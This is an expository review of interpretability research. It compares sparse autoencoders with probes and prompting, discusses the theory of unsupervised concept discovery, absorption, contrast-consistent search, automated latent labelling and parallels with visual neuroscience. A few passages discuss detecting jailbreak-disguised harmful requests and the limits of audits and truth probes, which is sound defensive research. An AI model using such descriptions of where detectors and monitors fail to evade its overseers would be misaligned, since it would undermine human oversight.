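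Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it", and for "rabbit" and "habit". They had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

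To check this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. They labeled the latents before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. The intervention is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme in this poem. They found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed the latents.

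In another finding, as Peng and colleagues summarise it, two sets of latents combine to give 95 when the model adds 36 and 59. One set represents an answer ending in 5, and the other represents sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. This would help to explain why earlier probes found both digits and approximate values in language models. The simplest way to test the labels is to run the model on new sums and see whether the latents are active on the sums their labels describe. Only an intervention like the one on the poem can show that the model uses the latents.

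Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. Even in those examples, the methods approximate the model's activity and leave out part of it.

### Results on listed concepts

When researchers compared autoencoders with supervised methods on concepts they had chosen in advance, the autoencoders usually lost.

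Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained an ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the few autoencoder latents that differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to a choice of five kinds of ordinary probe improved results. When they chose the probe with the best validation score for each task, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than with ordinary probes alone. Autoencoder probes also did not help on average when training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, although the researchers had expected a small set of meaningful latents to be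 an advantage there.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the phrase into French.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. A language model wrote passages with and without each concept. For steering, another model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

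| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its automated label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The detection results are weaker evidence against the autoencoders than they appear. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the automated labels of the autoencoders' own latents. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the best method, so the main problem was that many labels described their latents poorly. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so these passages were also a poor test of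 what the activations add for any method.

Better labels may also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. However, they used LoRA's published score instead of running it on their own concepts, which may have been easier, since prompting also did better on them than in AxBench. Their pipeline also can't label a latent for a concept that has no existing tag.

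Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a practical task, detecting harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. The best single latent did worse, even after the team trained the autoencoder further on conversations. In 2025 they announced that they would give autoencoder research lower priority, citing similar failures elsewhere and the small number of convincing successes. They didn't rule out returning to it, and they still recommended autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour.

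Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that this was a poor test of autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split the activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better than one that uses the full activations. His point is reasonable, but the team had also compared single latents with the probe, and a good latent for harmful intent should have performed nearly as well.

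### Inputs and outputs

Peng and colleagues reply that all these tests use the autoencoder for the wrong task. In detection and steering, the concept is an input, which the researcher names and then uses the method to find or produce. In discovery, the researcher asks which concepts are active while the model writes a poem, or which ones predict how many people click on a headline, and gets a list of concepts as output.

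One argument is that autoencoders should be expected to do worse than probes and prompting when researchers specify the concept in advance. The reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the latents starts at a disadvantage. Prompting is good at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. For discovery, however, even a latent that responds to only half the examples of a concept may help a researcher notice and label the concept.

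The researcher with the film reviews should therefore use a probe to detect sentiment and an autoencoder to look for other concepts her model represents. Nanda, who took part in the DeepMind work, likewise said that most of the impressive applications of autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

But the negative results still matter for discovery. A latent that detects a concept only in English will mislead researchers about what the model represents, whether or not they were looking for that concept. Labelling the data afterwards can correct a latent that responds to too few examples, but it cannot recover a concept that has no latent. The DeepMind team could not tell whether their model had no single representation of harmful intent or their autoencoder had failed to find it. If the autoencoder failed, a discovery run would have missed harmful intent too.

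Marks also describes a case between the two categories, in which a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender. The researcher knows about gender but has no labelled examples that separate it from profession, so an ordinary probe would help little even though she supplies the concept herself. She can instead read the labels of the latents that the classifier uses and switch off those that refer to gender. The example is weaker than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

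### Familiar concepts in unexpected places

Lindsey and colleagues described what they found using ordinary concepts, such as "rabbit" and "rhymes with 'it'". A researcher could have trained a probe to detect a planned "rabbit" at the line break if she had thought of looking there. They discovered where the concept appeared. The basketball jerseys are a similar case. Peng and colleagues also cite a study that used autoencoders to compare two versions of a language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". Archaic spelling is easy to understand, but few people would have put it on a list of concepts to look for.

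The latent for sums of a number near 40 and a number near 50 comes closest to a new concept, though it can be described in a few words. Researchers who study arithmetic think of digits, carries and totals, and would be unlikely to propose such sums as a category.

All these successes therefore involve concepts that researchers had overlooked rather than concepts without names, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' claim. They provide little evidence about whether autoencoders find nameless concepts, because researchers report the latents they can describe. A latent with no obvious description usually gets a poor score from automated labelling, and researchers move on to the next one.

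Supervised methods can also reveal overlooked concepts if researchers inspect what they respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to tell human writing from ChatGPT's and noticed that one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops. In their dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation.

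In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical sentences led researchers to suspect that many of the labels were wrong, and the ordinary probe again flagged the same sentences. But on sentences whose labels disagreed with the majority judgment of three language models, the latent was right considerably more often than the probe, perhaps because the probe had learned from the wrong labels. An autoencoder also provides many separate candidates, while a probe combines everything that helps its prediction into one direction. This makes the autoencoder more useful for discovery, though its advantage is smaller than a comparison with an uninspected probe would suggest.

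The two sides also have different kinds of evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues reported results for all 113 tasks, including those on which autoencoders did better. By contrast, the discoveries are mostly individual successes, and nobody knows how many important concepts the same searches missed. HypotheSAEs, a method that uses latents to generate hypotheses about text, is an exception because its developers compared it with several alternatives.

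### Rediscovering withheld concepts

One way to measure discovery is to withhold known labels during training, then check whether the method finds the concepts they name. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, without concept labels. They then used the labelled scenes of ADE20K to check whether any latent matched classes such as "person" or "toilet".

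The researchers divided each image into 256 patches and, for each class, looked for the single latent that best predicted which patches belonged to it. They ran the same test on three older methods. K-means assigns each patch to one cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation describes each patch as a sum of learned parts, which it can add but not subtract.

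In the table, average precision measures how well the best match ranks patches of the class above all other patches. Purity is the share of a candidate's 16 most active patches that belong to the same class.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a precision of at least 0.3 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
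| Standard autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Best autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The best autoencoder kept 64 of its 16,384 latents for each patch and was also trained to give a rough reconstruction from its earliest latents alone. It found about seven times as many classes as PCA or matrix factorisation. K-means produced slightly purer candidates but rarely captured a whole class, perhaps because it split each class among many clusters.

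The autoencoders had more chances than PCA to match a given class, because PCA had at most 1,024 components. But this difference alone cannot explain the result, because k-means had as many clusters as the autoencoders had latents and did worst of all. A set of 16,384 random directions would be a useful further control.

The result also depends on the network. When Beattie and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder on another vision model, Perception Encoder, the share of classes it found fell from 57.6% to 9.2%. Either that model doesn't represent these classes along single directions, or the autoencoder failed to find them. Training ordinary probes on the same activations would help decide between the two.

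This test scores latents only against human labels. A latent that captures something real but absent from ADE20K's classes scores nothing, so the test favours methods whose candidates resemble already labelled concepts. It measures how many familiar concepts a search recovers, and even the best autoencoder had no good match for 42% of them.

Beattie and colleagues also tried a search closer to real research. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly have subspecies that mimic each other's wing patterns so closely that they look almost identical. The researchers trained autoencoders on photographs of *Heliconius* and ranked the latents by how well they separated the two species in each of three mimic pairs. For each latent, they calculated how often a randomly chosen photograph of one species activated it more than a photograph of the other. The latent scores 0 if this happens 50% of the time,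 and 0.9 if it happens 95% or 5% of the time. This ranking needs species labels but no labels for wing features.

An expert on the butterflies, also a co-author, examined the top five latents for each pair. Between 60% and 100% of them matched traits that biologists use to tell the species apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing and the position of a red patch on the forewing. The top-ranked latent for one pair revealed a photograph with the wrong species label. The latents that matched no known trait may represent undiscovered traits or reflect accidents of the photographs, and a test based on known traits cannot distinguish these possibilities.

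## What unsupervised discovery tends to find and to miss

An algorithm that searches for concepts without labels still needs a rule for telling good candidates from bad ones. Sparse autoencoder training, for example, rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, whether or not those latents match the concepts the network uses. Rules like this determine which concepts a search finds easily and which it tends to miss.

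### Why activations alone don't settle the answer

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, researchers tried to train networks to learn *disentangled* representations, in which each unit matches one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning cannot achieve this without assumptions about both the model and the data.

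Two variables are enough to show the problem. Suppose a layer's two activations are the size *s* and the brightness *b* of an object, each measured from its average. Both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. Now define two other variables:

*u* = 0.6*s* + 0.8*b*

*v* = 0.8*s* − 0.6*b*.

*u* and *v* also follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and they are also independent. The data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so an unsupervised method has no basis for choosing size and brightness over *u* and *v*. More data would not help, because the cloud would have the same shape. A few objects labelled by size would be enough to distinguish the two pairs.

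An assumption of sparsity can break the tie between the original description and the rotated one. Suppose the two variables are instead "mentions a dog" and "is in French", and few texts have either property. Most texts with one property will not have the other, so they need only one non-zero number in the original description but two after the rotation. A sparse autoencoder will therefore favour the original description, which gives it a real chance of finding the right concepts, provided they are rare and mostly occur separately.

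Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general method for working out what a set of assumptions can guarantee. They treat activations as the result of two unknowns, a distribution of concepts and a rule that mixes the concepts into activations. The researcher lists the changes of variables that her assumptions about the distribution permit, and those that her assumptions about the mixing rule permit. Any change on both lists is an ambiguity that more data cannot remove.

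In the example of size and brightness, the normal distribution permits any rotation and a linear mixing rule permits any invertible linear change. Both permit rotations, so the ambiguity remains. If the researcher can assume that the concepts are independent and not normally distributed, the only remaining ambiguity is in the concepts' order and scale, which is the standard result for independent component analysis. The framework makes these assumptions explicit, but it cannot show that a language model satisfies them.

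In a large experimental comparison, Locatello and colleagues also found that the methods enforced the statistical properties they were designed to enforce, but found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. Researchers may therefore need labels to choose among models, even if they trained those models without any.

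### Common concepts before rare ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each input by adding up about 20 of them. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, to match the data. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common directions appeared in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

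Each of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

An autoencoder could miss 1,600 directions and still reconstruct its input almost as well, because many directions are rarely active. If their frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over this range, the most common 9% of directions account for almost 60% of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%.

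Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. As with the rotated variables, a method can reconstruct the data well with the wrong concepts. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other types let the number vary between inputs.

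Korznikov and colleagues argue that concepts would be even harder to recover from real activations, because real concepts are correlated. On a separate benchmark with correlated concepts, TopK again did best. But Korznikov and colleagues' artificial inputs were also unusually crowded, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions. In their later tests on a language model, the autoencoders used 80 to 320 latents to describe 2,304 dimensions. The recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to how many concepts an autoencoder finds in a real model, but the bias toward frequent concepts probably remains, because it follows from the training objective.

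The simplest remedy is to train the autoencoder on text where the missing concepts are more common. The researcher with the film reviews might find no latent for sarcasm in an autoencoder trained on general web pages, but find one after training on reviews. She only has to guess what kind of text might contain interesting concepts, which is easier than guessing the concepts themselves. This won't much help an auditor who is looking for behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million and doesn't know what triggers it.

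### Strong signals before weak ones

A concept can also be easy to miss because it accounts for little of the variation in the activations, even if it is common and the network computes it perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new lists.

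According to the later summary by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations at the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only around 5%. Both properties had the same role at this layer, since the only remaining step was to output each of them.

Part of the gap arose because the networks learned the easy property first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because there are many ways to compute a complicated property. A network can compute whether a sum is odd through several different intermediate steps, and these spread the signal over more dimensions.

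Properties present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly because a property present with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. If the network gave both properties equally large directions, the rarer one would contribute 36% as much variance.

Variance-based methods will therefore find the easy property first. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of the activations, the network's output was still perfectly accurate on the easy property, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. With more easy properties in the training task, the hard one moved to even later components. A plot of the top two components, a common way to inspect a network, would make it look as if the network computes only the easy property.

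Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because their training minimises squared error. If an autoencoder has room for only one more latent, leaving out the easy property leaves half the variance unexplained, while leaving out the hard one leaves a twentieth unexplained. The experiments did not include autoencoders, so this is an inference from the training objective, but Korznikov and colleagues' results on frequency make it plausible.

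The low-variance direction was just as important to the output. The researchers could push the activations along it to reverse the network's answer about the hard property for every input, without affecting its answers about the easy one. They needed a smaller push than for the easy property, because the two groups of activations were closer together.

The bias is common but not universal. In some image networks with shortcut connections between layers, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout developed a slight bias toward the hard property. In transformer layers near the output, properties with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence, explained more variance than yes-or-no properties of the same noun. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias with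 a fixed rule such as always looking harder for complicated concepts.

A researcher could try giving every dimension equal weight regardless of its variance. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this would introduce another large bias, because many dimensions contain only noise. In their small network, all but two dimensions are irrelevant to the output.

Causal tests don't solve the problem either, because researchers usually choose which directions to test with methods that favour high-variance concepts. A strong intervention on one representation can also hide another's contribution, making the first look like the only mechanism.

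Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from a complete description of what the system does. In their experiment, a researcher who did this would see that the easy property explains only one of the network's two outputs, and would know to keep looking. Nobody can list all the behaviours of a language model that need explaining, but a researcher can replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and check which behaviours change. If the model stops recognising sarcasm, the autoencoder has probably lost something the model uses to recognise it.

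Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of information that is in use but hard to find. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate results are also encrypted, so a search of the computer's memory would find no simple pattern, even though the calculation is systematic. Lampinen and colleagues use this to prove that computation doesn't require readable representations. They also point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Efficiency may likewise push neural networks toward simpler formats, which would make it unlikely for them to contain information this well hidden.

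### Directions, seeds and sizes

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each concept is a direction. The digits that Levy and Geva found on a circle don't fit this assumption well. A latent whose direction points at the digit 3 would probably also respond to 2 and 4, so an autoencoder might cover the circle with several overlapping latents. A researcher who read the latents' labels one at a time might not notice the circle. Squires and Ravikumar cite work by Hindupur and colleagues (2025) on such implicit assumptions. The assumptions differ between types of autoencoder, so two types can produce different concepts from the same activations.

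The same type of autoencoder can produce different concepts when researchers change only the random numbers at the start of training. Squires and Ravikumar attribute this finding to 2025 papers by Paulo and Belrose and by Leask and colleagues. Failing to find a concept in a single training run is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders in the same year to make the results for image models more stable. Researchers can't build on a concept that disappears when they repeat the analysis, but a stable method can still give wrong results.

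The number of latents also affects the results. As an autoencoder gets larger, a broad concept such as "pet" may *split* into narrower ones such as "dog" and "cat". A related problem is *absorption*, in which a latent for the broad concept remains but does not activate on some of the inputs it should cover, because a latent for a narrower concept activates instead.

The sparsity penalty helps explain both problems. Suppose "pet" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), so a text about a dog has activations of (1, 1). With a separate latent for each concept, both have a value of 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A single latent with the combined direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same activations with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined latent, and the "pet" latent stays off when the text is about a dog.

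Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a clear example in autoencoders trained on a Google embedding model, which turns each text into a single list of numbers. They looked for the latent that best detected words beginning with "a". The table shows how often that latent was active for four groups of these words.

| Number of latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
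|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the autoencoder with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the cases where the first letter was "a". A researcher who used only this autoencoder might conclude that the model has no general representation of the first letter. The largest autoencoder had a latent for "a" as well as latents for the pairs.

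Part of the difference comes from the sparsity setting, since the autoencoder with 2,048 latents could use only 32 at a time and the largest could use 128. When the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use 128 as well, the dip disappeared.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for the same problem in autoencoders trained on images. They reason that if a latent for "tennis racket" is active, the latent for "tennis" should be active too, and that stronger evidence for the racket should go with stronger evidence for tennis. They found that absorption systematically violates these requirements. Besides abrupt absorption, they describe a "soft" kind, in which the broad latent weakens as the narrow one strengthens. A researcher who checked only whether the "tennis" latent was on or off would miss the soft kind.

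### The case for larger autoencoders

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give a more optimistic account of these failures. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of *atomic* features, only a few of which are active for any input. They prove that if the inputs also contain varied enough combinations of these features, no other equally economical description fits the representations exactly. Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply here because the proof adds assumptions, chiefly sparsity, that the rotated variables in the first example don't satisfy.

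Real autoencoders have fewer latents than a model has features, so they can't find every feature. The researchers prove that an autoencoder will recover the most common ones if it has the right sparsity and reconstructs the data nearly as well as possible. Such an autoencoder with *m* latents recovers each feature whose frequency is at least some constant multiple of *T*, the combined frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common. *T* shrinks as *m* grows, so a larger autoencoder recovers the same features as a smaller one and adds rarer ones.

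On this account, the bias toward frequent concepts is orderly, and researchers can reduce it by using larger autoencoders. But the theorem's guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the number of latents, *m*, so doubling it would take four times as many latents. In simulations the researchers recovered a much larger share of the features, so autoencoders can probably find more than the theorem guarantees.

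They tested the theory on two embedding models, with autoencoders of nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger one. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15% for principal components. More frequent features were more likely to persist.

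These results are good evidence that autoencoders of different sizes don't divide up the activations in wholly arbitrary ways. They are weaker evidence that the models use the shared directions. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two matching directions. The shared structure could also come from the text, since Heap and colleagues found that even randomised networks preserve enough of the text's structure to produce interpretable latents. Running the test on randomised copies of the two models would show how much agreement the text alone can produce.

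The theory does not necessarily conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' simulations, in which autoencoders of exactly the right size missed most of the concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem assumes a strict limit on the number of active features, and they used TopK autoencoders, which did best in those simulations. Both results suggest using an autoencoder with such a limit and trying several values for it, but neither provides a reliable way to tell which value is right.

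It is not yet known whether the same remedy works outside embedding models. The researchers suggest testing the theory next on the internal layers of language models, where most interpretability research takes place. For now, anyone claiming that a model lacks a broad concept should at least check several sizes and sparsity settings.

### The most prominent feature

Some unsupervised methods look for one particular concept. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which tries to find what a language model knows without using labels for truth. The method turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Paris is in France: yes" and "Paris is in France: no". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the method trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1, and rewards it for being confident. Because it needs no labels, the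 method could in principle reveal what a model knows about questions that people can't answer.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can also satisfy this requirement. A probe meets it perfectly if it gives one statement in each pair a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, regardless of which statement is true. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to do this, of which only one matches the truth for every pair and another is wrong for every pair.

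Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can usually fit any pattern over ten pairs. When there are many more pairs than dimensions, the probe can fit only some of the possible patterns, so the proof alone doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and found settings in which unsupervised methods produced classifiers that predicted a prominent feature other than knowledge. They conclude that these methods seem to find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent.

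The result from Farquhar and colleagues matters for audits because a language model represents what other people believe as well as what is true. Suppose every question in a dataset appears in a conversation with a character who has firm opinions. "The character would agree" is then as consistent as "this is true", because the character agrees with one statement in each pair and rejects the other. If the character's opinion is more prominent in the activations than the truth, the probe may learn the opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

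Better consistency requirements might rule out some of the alternatives, but a coherent character's beliefs would satisfy most requirements that the truth satisfies. Labels are a more direct remedy, because a researcher can collect questions with known answers that the character gets wrong and check whether the probe matches the correct answers or the character's. To apply the probe to questions nobody can answer, she still has to assume that it works the same way there.

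### Putting names to latents

Researchers still use human vocabulary to describe what the latents stand for. An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually label them automatically. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each latent from up to 15 passages. A second copy of the model then used the description to separate 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that did not. The latent's score was the share of passages the model sorted correctly.

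This procedure favours descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to French cheese, and the language model describes it as "food". All 50 passages about French cheese fit the description, so the second copy of the model sorts them correctly. If only two of the 50 random passages mention food, it also sorts the other 48 correctly, and the description scores 98%. A fairer test would include passages about bread and English cheese, but whoever chose them would already have to suspect that the description was too broad.

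The procedure also describes each latent from the passages that activate it most, which may not be typical. A latent that responds strongly to insults and weakly to any second-person pronoun could be labeled "insults", even if most of its activity has nothing to do with them. Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions on passages with different levels of activation, which should lower the score in such a case, but the descriptions still come from only the strongest activations.

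The problem is worse for a concept that has no name. Its latent will probably get either the nearest familiar label or a score so low that researchers discard it. Even a search that started without a concept list then yields only concepts that a language model can describe in a short phrase. There are far more of these than any list of labelled examples covers, but they exclude the nameless concepts that unsupervised discovery seemed most promising for finding.

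High scores are not reliable either. Heap and colleagues had randomised the network, but Korznikov and colleagues kept it unchanged and restricted the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In one version, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

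The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents. The probe column shows how accurately the single best latent detects a concept such as a text's topic, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing column shows whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe | Editing |
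|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labelling scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.87–0.88 for the version whose directions stayed near their starting points. With a random encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted versions had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". With so many latents, some will match a recognisable concept by chance.

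The near-tie in labelling scores is less damaging than it looks, because the version that achieved it could still learn a good deal. If a latent starts at right angles to a real concept's direction, training can combine 0.8 of the starting direction with 0.6 of the concept's. The result stays within the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. The encoder could also learn freely, so the latent could become active on the right inputs even though its direction was partly wrong. Raising the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with such a concept, lowered the probe score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

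Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted ones 30 times, on three layers from two language models. The fully trained ones explained significantly more variance every time, and did significantly better in 21 comparisons on the probe test and 20 on the editing test. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. A new autoencoder that clearly beat all the restricted versions would be better evidence of real learning than a high score alone.

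Researchers therefore can't use labelling scores to distinguish concepts the network learned from patterns that any large collection of latents would contain. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a latent without a good description may represent a concept that has no name, or nothing at all. Before discarding such a latent, a researcher could check whether it reappears in autoencoders with other random seeds and sizes, and whether changing it affects the model's output consistently. If it passes both checks, she has a reason to study its examples herself, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's positions, even though no language model could tell her what the examples have in common.

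## The same problem in neuroscience: choosing the stimuli

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone trained a probe. To learn what a neuron in the visual system responds to, an experimenter shows an animal a set of images, or *stimuli*, and counts how often the neuron fires. The stimulus that makes it fire most is its *preferred stimulus*. The set of images has the same role as a concept list, because an experimenter who never shows a corner can't discover that a neuron prefers corners.

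### Bars and edges

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in cats' primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They projected small spots onto a screen and got little response, until one neuron fired rapidly as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The neuron had responded to the shadow of the slide's edge. They went on to find many neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle, and bars became a standard stimulus for V1.

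Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, point out that the choice of stimuli has shaped accounts of how vision works. Experimenters picked images using intuition, earlier findings and luck, which led them from spots to oriented lines, then curves, and eventually objects such as faces. They may have missed other images that would have excited the same neurons more.

Later recordings from V1 suggest that this did happen. *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles* (Bae, Kim and Kim, 2021) describes a study in which Tang and colleagues showed macaques a much wider range of patterns. Many neurons in the upper layers of V1 were highly selective for corners, curves and junctions. Most of these neurons also preferred certain orientations, so an experimenter who used only bars would have got a clear result and had no reason to look further.

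Olshausen's lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* list five problems with the standard view of V1. The slides are based on a 2004 book chapter by Olshausen and David Field, who expanded the argument in a 2005 article.

One problem is that researchers record from a biased sample of neurons. Electrodes mostly pick up neurons with large electrical signals and high firing rates, and experimenters tend to keep the ones that respond to their stimuli. Olshausen estimates that researchers miss 5–10% of neurons because their signals are small, 5–10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. If these groups didn't overlap, 20–40% of neurons would remain. Olshausen calls 40% a generous estimate of the share that researchers have adequately sampled.

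The stimuli are biased too, and researchers can't fix this by testing every possible image. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible images. Olshausen asks whether the traditional division of V1 neurons into simple, complex and hypercomplex cells is real or a result of stimulating them with bars. Theories are also biased, because researchers have an incentive to show where a theory fits the data rather than where it fails.

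The fourth problem is that experimenters study neurons one at a time, though each depends heavily on the others. According to studies Olshausen cites, signals relayed from the eyes account for less than 35% of a V1 neuron's response, and ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variation in its responses. These figures come from different experiments and measure different things. The last problem, "ecological deviance", is the gap between laboratory conditions and everyday vision.

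The 85% in the title is higher than the 60% of neurons left unsampled because models also predict the sampled neurons poorly. If models explain about 40% of the activity of the sampled 40% in natural conditions, then about 16% of V1 is understood (0.4 × 0.4), which leaves roughly 85%. Multiplying a share of neurons by a share of variance gives only a rough estimate, but it illustrates how decades of consistent results can come from a small part of a system.

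Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended simple stimuli in a 2005 article, *In Praise of Artifice*. They agreed that a good model of vision should predict responses to natural scenes, but argued that such scenes are a bad tool for building one. If a neuron fires at a photograph of a horse in a field, it may be responding to the horse, the grass, the horizon or the brightness of the sky. But an experimenter can rotate a bar without changing its length or brightness, so she knows any change in firing is due to its angle.

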